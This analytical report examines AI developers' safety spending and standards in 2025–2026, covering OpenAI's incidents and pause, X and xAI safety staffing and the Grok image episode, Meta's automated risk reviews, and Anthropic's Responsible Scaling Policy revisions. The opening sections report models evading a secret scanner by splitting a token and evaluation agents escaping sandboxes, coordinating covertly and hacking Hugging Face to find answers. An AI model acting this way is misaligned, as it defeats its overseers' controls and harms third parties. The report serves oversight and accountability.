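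Another time, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem, but a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. To keep the scanner from detecting the whole token, the model split it into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, and each step could look harmless on its own.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the session as a whole and can interrupt it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity and restored limited access.

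OpenAI had designed the old evaluations for models that work for shorter periods, so giving testers three more months with them would probably not have helped. In that respect, the case supports the companies' view that time is a poor measure of quality. But it also shows that automation can't shorten every test. If a model can spend a week on one task, observing it takes at least a week, however many copies run in parallel, so a test period of a few days would be too short.

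The episode gives mixed evidence on whether the standard held. The evaluations failed, but the limited release and the monitoring worked as a backup, and OpenAI withdrew a useful model from its own staff despite the inconvenience. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. If that is right, it needs to spend more on monitoring models in use, and the budget for testing before release covers a smaller part of the safety work.

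### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected other OpenAI models to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack happened while the company was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a test called ExploitGym. In the test, an agent, which is a copy of a model that can run programs and take actions by itself, has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

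The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection. During earlier training runs, agents had learned to communicate by leaving files there for one another. They had also found a way to make Artifactory send internet requests for them.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack were among those 198. Stuck agents began looking for answers on other companies' systems. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 helped attack Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain. They ran code on its production servers and took internal credentials.

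The dates below come from OpenAI, except for the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which Not For Private Gain reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the message board | No response known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team noticed message-board activity and internet access in late May |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it need not stop |
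| 4 July | Caused Artifactory to crash | Opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the board | No response known |
| 10–12 July | Used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face | No response known; Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | Received a security alert and began stopping the evaluations |

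OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although an internal team had seen signs of it in late May. This happened before the reported breakup of Preparedness, so having a central team for catastrophic risks did not ensure that the warning reached those leaders.

OpenAI already had tools that could have helped. It monitored its models' chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce as they work, on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these evaluations. When it later tested its current monitoring system on the incident, it found that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a separate test, using the normal ChatGPT setup could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

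There was a reason to use weaker safeguards in a hacking test, since if a model refuses to try, testers don't learn what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. That reason applies much less to monitoring, because a monitor can watch a model without making it less capable. OpenAI has said it concentrated its monitors on the work it considered most dangerous. Wider coverage would have cost more because monitoring uses compute, but the company has not said that cost influenced its choice. There is also no evidence that it had cut monitoring beforehand. The incident shows a gap in coverage, which could have existed even while the monitoring budget was rising.

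OpenAI may have followed its safety standard as written. Not For Private Gain argues that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable, but it does not identify a clause of the Preparedness Framework that the evaluation broke. Judged by results, however, protection clearly failed, and the company itself wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

The risk had also grown. A sandbox that was adequate for models that gave up easily was no longer adequate for persistent models that shared what they had learned. Keeping the same level of protection would have required more isolation and monitoring, most of which OpenAI added only after the attack. Risk can grow faster than protection in this way even when a company cuts nothing.

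### The August 2026 pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed whether each piece of work could safely restart. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

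On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move into more secure environments, and the company was moving safety and alignment work first. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

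OpenAI's delay to its largest training run is good evidence of risk mitigation that required a sacrifice. The delay could set back later products while the company was competing with Anthropic for business customers and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. A company that only wanted to appear careful could have published a new policy and continued training. A count of safety staff or grants would miss most of the losses from a delay, because they would never appear in a safety budget.

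The size of that cost is unknown; OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. Outside experts told *Fortune* that the compute for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the engineering work and the delay. The delay would have cost OpenAI less if it used the chips for customers or other research in the meantime than if it left them idle.

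The 20 percent overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is a share of the inference compute (the computing a model does to produce output) being monitored, and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. If monitored work made up a quarter of a company's compute, a 20 percent overhead would add 5 percent to the total. The true fraction is not public, so the overhead can't be converted into a share of total compute used for safety. The wider safeguard does require ongoing compute, in addition to the one-off work of rebuilding the sandboxes.

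Some of this spending also served OpenAI's own interests, since its agents had taken control of part of its infrastructure and any company would pay to prevent a recurrence. The slowdown was also partial. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. But OpenAI did more than repair the flaws the agents had used. It also held back its largest training run, saying it wanted more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

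The pause came in the same weeks as the reported end of the Preparedness team. Anyone who judged OpenAI's safety spending by the team names on its organisation chart would have seen a fall that summer, even though the company was adding monitors and moving staff to safety work.

The pause partly supports OpenAI's claim that it acts on its framework. OpenAI restricted work on Astra, as the framework required for a Critical model. But the company had also said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain points out that it had not done so since April 2025. The framework therefore contained no specific safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI had to write the requirements while applying them. They may have been strict, but there was no earlier version to compare them with, so nobody could check whether time pressure had weakened them.

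OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, ten days after it described the pause. It had said it would first check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, but it did not specify in either of its August posts on the pause how much evidence would be enough.

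## Staff cuts and automated risk review at X, xAI and Meta

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and cut most of its workforce. X has since become part of xAI, the frontier developer Musk founded in 2023. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, used her legal powers to make X answer questions about online hate, and published the answers in January 2024. X's staffing figures therefore come from the company itself, whereas the only known count of OpenAI's remaining AGI safety staff in 2024 was one former employee's estimate.

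### X's figures

The percentages below come from eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, and the number of people comes from eNCA's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff*. All are worldwide figures.

| Staff at X | Fall after the takeover |
|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | One third (1,213 people) |
| Trust and safety engineers | 80 percent |
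| Moderators whom X employed directly | More than half |
| Public policy staff | Almost 80 percent |

Trust and safety headcount fell, but its share of X's staff may well have risen over the same period. Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps* puts the company's overall staff cut in 2022 at around 80 percent. If both figures covered the same kinds of worker, trust and safety would have lost a third of its people but more than tripled as a share of the workforce. The two figures probably cover different kinds of worker, though, because the trust and safety figure includes contractors and the overall one may not.

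X later listed 1,849 moderators in its European reports, but that figure can't extend the series either. It leaves out engineers and other safety staff, so comparing it with the Australian total would exaggerate the fall.

### The power behind the disclosure

Under Australia's Online Safety Act, the government sets expectations for how online services handle harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner can issue a notice requiring a company to report on how it meets them, and can publish a summary of the answers. Companies that ignore a notice risk penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published 2nd transparency report on child sexual exploitation*. Because the Commissioner chooses the questions, it could ask X for staff numbers by role, which the company had never made public.

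Enforcement is slow when a company resists. In February 2023 the Commissioner sent Twitter a separate notice about child sexual exploitation. Twitter merged into a new company, X Corp., the next month, and X argued in court that it did not have to answer a notice addressed to Twitter. X lost the case and its appeal. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* reports that the Federal Court then ordered a penalty of A$650,000, which the judge described as near the maximum. Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia’s eSafety Commissioner* dates that order to May 2026, more than three years after the notice.

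X also challenged a March 2024 notice about terrorist material. A tribunal eventually found that eSafety had the power to ask questions in such notices. By then, the regulator had published the other companies' answers, including those about their moderators, in *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2025), with nothing from X. X's staffing before and after the takeover is on record, but that report could not show what happened to it later.

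### X's standard after the cuts

In January 2026, X said it still had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. That standard describes an outcome, so staff cuts alone can't breach it.

Two of the explanations in the consistency test might apply. Twitter could have been overstaffed, or X could have replaced people with software. The staff losses count against the second, because X lost a much larger share of the engineers who build and repair automated detection than of its trust and safety staff as a whole. A small team can keep a finished system running for a while, but it will struggle to adapt it to new kinds of abuse.

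Inman Grant, who once worked at Twitter, said the cuts had combined with the return of thousands of banned accounts to create a "perfect storm" for harmful content. The effect of the staff cuts is therefore hard to isolate. Any rise in hateful posts could have come from the returning users, and X could have reinstated them without cutting staff.

There is still little evidence of how the staff cuts affected moderation at X. In October 2026 Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users report. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, reviews had become faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal material. Reports that began in 2026 can show whether X is improving now, but not whether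 the cuts made moderation worse without equivalent figures from before October 2022.

### Safety staff at xAI

In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI, the maker of Grok (Ha, 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*). No regulator has published staff numbers for xAI like those for X, so most of what is known comes from people who worked there.

The only specific figure appeared in the *Washington Post*. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

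Some public evidence is consistent with this. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card more than a month later. Two weeks after the release, an employee wrote on X that the safety team "urgently need strong engineers/researchers", The Verge reported. In early December, three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, followed in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

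Former employees have made more serious accusations. One told Field, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that many colleagues were disillusioned by the company's disregard for safety. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", a remark that The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* repeats, and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Several outlets carried these quotations, but all of them come from the same two anonymous sources. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a related accusation from a named engineer, Devin Kim. In a lawsuit filed in California, he alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety problems.

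Musk answered the February criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). This is the most extreme form of the argument that safety work has moved to another budget. It could be true of a company where every engineer has time for safety and somebody has the authority to stop a launch. But people at X told the *Post* that their safety teams had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with a concern, which should have been easy if everyone had taken on the work.

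This evidence does not show that xAI cut its safety staff during 2025. Two or three people is a small team, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with. The December departures were a loss, but xAI advertised new safety jobs in early 2026, so its spending may have risen that year.

### The Grok image episode

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so any user could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then sent Grok a large number of requests to undress real women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly.

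*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports, from records of Grok's posts, that the chatbot then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women.

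The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed about 65 percent as sexualised and identified 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The group's definition also included people in underwear or swimwear. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and so treats an estimate of a broader category as a minimum for a narrower one. Musk said he was not aware of any "naked underage images". That category is narrower still, so his statement could be true even if the estimate is right.

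X's response came in stages:

- On 3 January it blamed users who asked for illegal images and threatened to suspend them, but announced no change to Grok, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).
- On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Critics said the company was charging for abuse.
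- The following week it said that Grok's account on X would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and her colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

X also said it would block such images where they were illegal, and xAI promised the same for the separate Grok app. The *Post* found that US users could still make them in the app afterward. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. Hosting existing images is a different failure from generating new ones, but a company with zero tolerance would have to prevent both.

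X's safety standard failed, judging by the results, but it is less clear whether a lack of staff was the cause. Safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce sexual images of children and celebrities, according to the *Post*'s sources. xAI had also changed its rules for staff who labelled training examples. It once told them to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but by the summer of 2025 it allowed some of them to label AI-generated nudes. One worker on the image generator estimated that Grok had been complying with about 90 percent of requests to undress someone.

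If these accounts are right, a larger safety team would have helped only if managers had listened to it. People had found the problem before the launch but lacked the authority to stop it. The company also had commercial reasons to continue, since average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in December.

Some of the cost appeared later elsewhere in the accounts. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that SpaceX's share prospectus warned that investigations into the images could lead to lawsuits and loss of access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past". The company had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about Grok, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. How much of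 that relates to Grok is not known, but even a tenth of it, $53 million, would pay 50 safety engineers about $1 million each for a year. Money for lawsuits doesn't count as risk mitigation spending, because it pays for harm the company failed to prevent.

### Meta's spending totals

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that the company had invested over $20 billion in safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year. Around 40,000 people worked on safety and security. The $20 billion total covers all of Meta's services, so it doesn't separate out how much the company spends on the risks of its AI models.

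Zuckerberg's figures suggest that spending had grown, because the other $15 billion works out at only about $2 billion a year. But a later cut wouldn't show up in a running total. If Meta had halved its spending to $2.5 billion a year after that testimony, the total would still have reached $25 billion two years later. Meta was even less specific in May 2025, when it answered questions about risk reviews by saying it had invested billions of dollars in user privacy.

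### Automated risk reviews

Those questions came from the broadcaster NPR, which had obtained internal documents about how Meta checks new products. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Until then, changes to Instagram or Facebook needed approval from human reviewers, who considered whether a change might expose private data, harm children or spread dangerous content.

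Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with its Irish headquarters. According to reports in October 2025, Meta was also laying off risk review staff, so the change reduced the number of reviewers as well as the time they spent on each product.

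The 90 percent figure and Meta's reply are compatible if nine in ten product changes are low-risk, which is plausible for a company that makes thousands of small updates. This is harder to accept because the documents show that Meta was considering automating reviews for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. According to NPR, the product team also often decides whether a project is low-risk, and Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

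Meta has since disputed how much the AI decides. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," an executive named Sherman said in IAPP's *Meta’s risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. He also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, which could be consistent with his denial if people write the rules and the software applies them. A later account, Digital Watch's *New AI system improves product safety checks at Meta*, describes a system that fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and flags risks early, with human experts still central. None of these statements includes an error rate.

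Critics doubt that software can review product risks at all. *Does Meta care about user safety?*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that risk assessment requires several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. It points out that Meta changed its chatbot rules only after news outlets reported sexual conversations with minors. That example also suggests a limit of automation, since a system that applies a company's policy perfectly will approve anything harmful that the policy permits.

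The old process also had gaps. Meta told the Australian regulator that, before introducing end-to-end encryption on Messenger and Instagram's private messages, it had done a broader risk assessment but had not assessed how well it could still detect terrorist material. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automation could remove duplicated effort if people checked the results. Reviewers with fewer routine forms to read might well catch more of the serious problems.

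### Why error rates matter

Meta's case fits the first explanation in the consistency test, lower unit costs, but its staff numbers would also fall if it had stopped reviewing risks carefully. As with OpenAI's automated tests, only comparing the errors of the old and new methods can show which explanation is correct.

The most important measure of a risk review is recall, the proportion of risky changes it catches before launch. Overall accuracy is not enough, because it can be high even when the review misses every serious risk. If a company reviewed 10,000 product changes a year and 100 carried a serious risk, a system that approved everything would be right 99 percent of the time and miss all 100. Precision, the proportion of warnings that are justified, shows how often the review delays harmless products.

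The company has to measure recall across the whole process, including the decision about which projects people see, and it needs the same figure for the old system. If human reviewers caught 85 of 100 risky changes, a new process that catches 90 meets the old standard, while one that catches 60 does not. Even with higher recall, more risky changes can get through if the volume grows. If faster reviews let teams launch twice as many changes, 200 of them risky, a process that catches 90 percent would miss 20, compared with 15 before.

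Meta's audits could supply these figures, but only if they are large or well designed. If the AI approves 9,000 changes and ten of them are seriously dangerous, an auditor who rechecks 300 at random has about a 70 percent chance of finding none of the ten. A better method is to submit invented projects with known flaws to both the AI and experienced reviewers, without marking the projects as invented, and compare how many of the flaws each catches.

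Content moderation already produces some error data. Users in the European Union have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*. That figure measures wrongful action against users who complained, not how many harmful posts stayed up. EU reporting templates also include the precision and recall of automated moderation, as Maynard explains. Meta has said language models now outperform people at moderation in some policy areas, but judging a post against a written rule is easier than predicting how millions of people might misuse a new feature.

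Low error rates can also become outdated. X's filters usually found child sexual abuse material by matching pictures against a database of known illegal images. An image that Grok had just created or altered was not in the database, so it did not automatically trigger a warning. The filters could have scored almost perfectly on old material in December 2025 and still missed the new images a few weeks later.

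## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: promises about resources and promises about results

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, scored highest of those that Stelling and colleagues compared. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, with a log of the changes, so outsiders can check whether each version committed the company to a set level of resources, committed it to a result or only stated an aim. They can also check whether a smaller safety budget would have violated each version.

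### The first version

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or would show early signs of being able to replicate by itself.

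The main promises were about results. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have enough security that criminals would be unlikely to steal it and governments would find theft expensive. Before Anthropic released one, world-class experts had to attack it and fail to get information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. If the company could build a model but couldn't yet protect it to this standard, it would pause.

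Anthropic also included some input measures. It expected the expert attacks to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (which counts better training methods as extra computing power) had grown fourfold.

The promise closest to a budget was to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". This made the promise to pause more believable, because a company that has raised money on the expectation of frequent new models may not be able to afford to stop. But Anthropic named no cash reserve or other figure, and outsiders had no way to check whether it was keeping the promise. In the October 2024 rules on pausing, the company instead promised to "set expectations with internal stakeholders". Version 3.4, from July 2026, has neither sentence.

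### The 1 percent figure

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by training it further, giving it software tools or improving the prompts. Anthropic wrote in the changelog to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, that it had replaced specifics such as "using 1% of compute for elicitation" with more general requirements. The 2023 policy set no minimum budget for testing, although the quoted phrase sounds like one.

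Anthropic's policy classed a model as ASL-3 if it already had a dangerous ability, or if it could gain one through improvements costing less than 1 percent of its total training cost. For a hypothetical model that cost $200 million to train, testers had to consider what someone could do with up to $2 million of extra work. They couldn't rely on the model refusing dangerous requests, because Anthropic thought an attacker could almost certainly remove the training behind those refusals for less than 1 percent of the training cost.

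This definition still affected the testing budget. To rule out that $2 million of work would unlock a dangerous ability, Anthropic had to do some of that work or have good reasons to think it would fail. But it never promised to spend the money, so dropping the figure doesn't show that it cut its testing.

Under the new rule, Anthropic had to show that its researchers could not get useful results from a model even with the resources of a realistic attacker. This is better in one respect, because an attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the model cost. One percent of a $5 million training run is $50,000, which a criminal group might easily exceed, while 1 percent of a $1 billion run is $10 million. But the new rule also replaced a number with a judgement, so a company that was short of money could assume that realistic attackers have few resources, and it would be hard to prove that it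 had broken the rule.

### More results and fewer inputs in October 2024

Anthropic described the other changes in version 2.0 as a move towards outcomes. To release an ASL-3 model, it now had to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy set no number of hours, level of access or pass mark for this testing, so its promise about results had no measurable threshold.

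The company also extended the interval between its regular tests from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. In its online log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its last round under the old rules was three days late. Some of those tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that this posed minimal risk, but without those techniques the tests could have understated what the models could do.

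The log gives no staff hours or compute for either period, so it can't show whether the total amount of testing fell.

Version 2.0 added one clear measure of resources. Anthropic expected that meeting its ASL-3 security standard would require about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. This was not a commitment, but outsiders could have roughly compared it with job titles, and the number of staff it implied would have grown with the company. Version 3.4 contains no such figure.

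### The exclusion of insiders in May 2025

The ASL-3 security standard protects against theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all a thief needs to run a copy. Until May 2025, it covered theft by Anthropic's own employees, except for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. It defined them as people who have continuing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

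Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave two reasons. It argued that the biological and chemical threats it worried about involved many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets around the safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so those employees did not significantly affect the risk.

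The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker. One employee who stole a model and published it could give thousands of people an unprotected copy. The definition also covers everyone who can request access, and Anthropic did not say how many people that included.

The change shows how a company can keep the name of a standard while reducing what it has to pay for. Anthropic still promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers, but it no longer had to defend against the employees best placed to steal a model. There is no evidence that it cut spending on that defence, and the same footnote commits it to strengthening its insider protections for higher security levels. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2 when the revision took effect, so the company had lowered a requirement that did not yet apply.

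### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of competitors, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

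The biggest difference is in the rules for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under version 2.2, such a model required at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop theft by governments. In version 3.0, security of about that strength is only a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan is to do the following:

- fund and complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems
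- assess its models' alignment systematically
- build an internal red team that finds more potential jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them.

Most of these items are activities. Anthropic could complete every security project and still be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. The red-team goal is closer to a result, because Anthropic can compare its own team's findings with the outsiders'.

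Anthropic retained a firmer promise for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models, including filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. This is an outcome standard, so a cheaper filter can meet it.

The company added two new documents to the policy. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, describe the dangers of its models, the protections in place and the reasons for continuing. By 2 April Anthropic had met two of its roadmap goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Meeting these goals shows that work was under way, but not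 how much safer the models had become.

Anthropic had made four further, smaller revisions by July. One of them, in May, changed the threshold for AI that helps create new chemical or biological weapons. A model used to reach it by significantly helping an expert-backed team. It now has to substitute for the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need, which is a higher bar. Anthropic also loosened the harm requirement from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, so the threshold now covers less severe weapons. Such definitions affect the budget because they determine when a company has to pay for more protection.

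### Budget cuts under version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) directly mentions the size of the safety budget once. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The phrase dates from October 2024. Anthropic doesn't define "sufficient", and the same officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means.

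The roadmap goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal easier just because the company can't meet it. Its Risk Reports must mention any missed goals and changes to the roadmap, as well as noteworthy changes to the protections described in the previous report. If a change to those protections is permanent, the company should try hard to keep it from significantly increasing the risk.

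The table applies these rules to some hypothetical cuts.

| Cut | Would it breach version 3.4? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loses half its safety researchers and doesn't replace them | Not automatically | The policy sets no minimum, but the officer must ensure that resources are sufficient |
| It installs a cheaper filter against weapons requests | Only if protection gets worse | Its protections must stay at least as robust as before |
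| It drops a roadmap goal to save money | No, if it reports the change | The goals are not binding |
| It ends some of the monitoring described in a Risk Report | Probably not, if it reports the change | It must also try to prevent a significant rise in risk |
| It publishes Risk Reports once a year | Yes | They are due every three to six months |
| It cancels the outside review of its procedures | Yes | The review is due about once a year |
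| It leaves the officer's post empty | Yes | The policy requires the post |

The clearest breaches involve documents and procedures, which cost little compared with research staff and compute. Anthropic could cut its research budget very deeply without clearly breaking a rule, as long as the officer considered the remaining resources sufficient.

The reporting duty covers practices, not spending, so it would reveal only some cuts. If Anthropic reduced the team reviewing a monitoring system's alerts from ten people to three, its description of the system might still be accurate. A change made just after the date a report covers could also go unreported for about seven months, because that date can be up to 30 days before publication and the next report may follow six months later.

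The annual outside review is also limited to checking whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review, so a reviewer could confirm that an officer was in charge of allocating resources without judging whether the amount was enough.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic consults on the policy, can also request a review. The reviewers may criticise the company's reasoning in public but may not disclose confidential details such as a model's cost.

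Employees may be the best check on a budget cut. They can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Reports. Before July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance saw them, but Anthropic narrowed the group to protect sensitive information as the company grew.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any significantly better protection a competitor introduces, if it could do so at a similar or lower cost. It makes no such promise for protections that would cost it more than they cost the competitor.

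### The dispute over the lower standard

Critics have accused Anthropic of lowering its standard to fit what it could afford. They include the research organisation GovAI, commenters on LessWrong and, in October 2026, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Anthropic defends its rewrite of the policy as an answer to a collective action problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to choices that cost the company commercially.

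According to the collective-action argument, the total risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Anthropic would also lose its influence over other developers and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A promise to pause unilaterally could therefore make the world less safe.

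The argument depends on the claim that losing Anthropic's research and influence would do more harm than its unprotected models would. This claim is hard to test, and any frontier developer could make it about itself. If they all did, none would pause. In version 1.0, Anthropic warned against this kind of "race to the bottom", writing that a danger from other companies' models did not make the same danger acceptable in its own. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

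In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. By February 2026 the behaviour of competitors had become the basis for the whole policy, although Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

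Competition and cost are difficult to separate here. A three-month delay costs a company little if its rivals also wait, but may lose it many customers if they don't. A single company can therefore be unable to afford a standard that the whole industry could adopt together, so Anthropic and its critics may partly be describing the same problem.

But the argument doesn't explain every change. Whatever its rivals did, Anthropic could have kept its promise to prepare its finances for a pause, or its estimate of the security staff it needed. Its general explanation for removing detailed requirements is that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid. That objection is reasonable for a list of software tools, but less so for a broad staffing range that was never binding.

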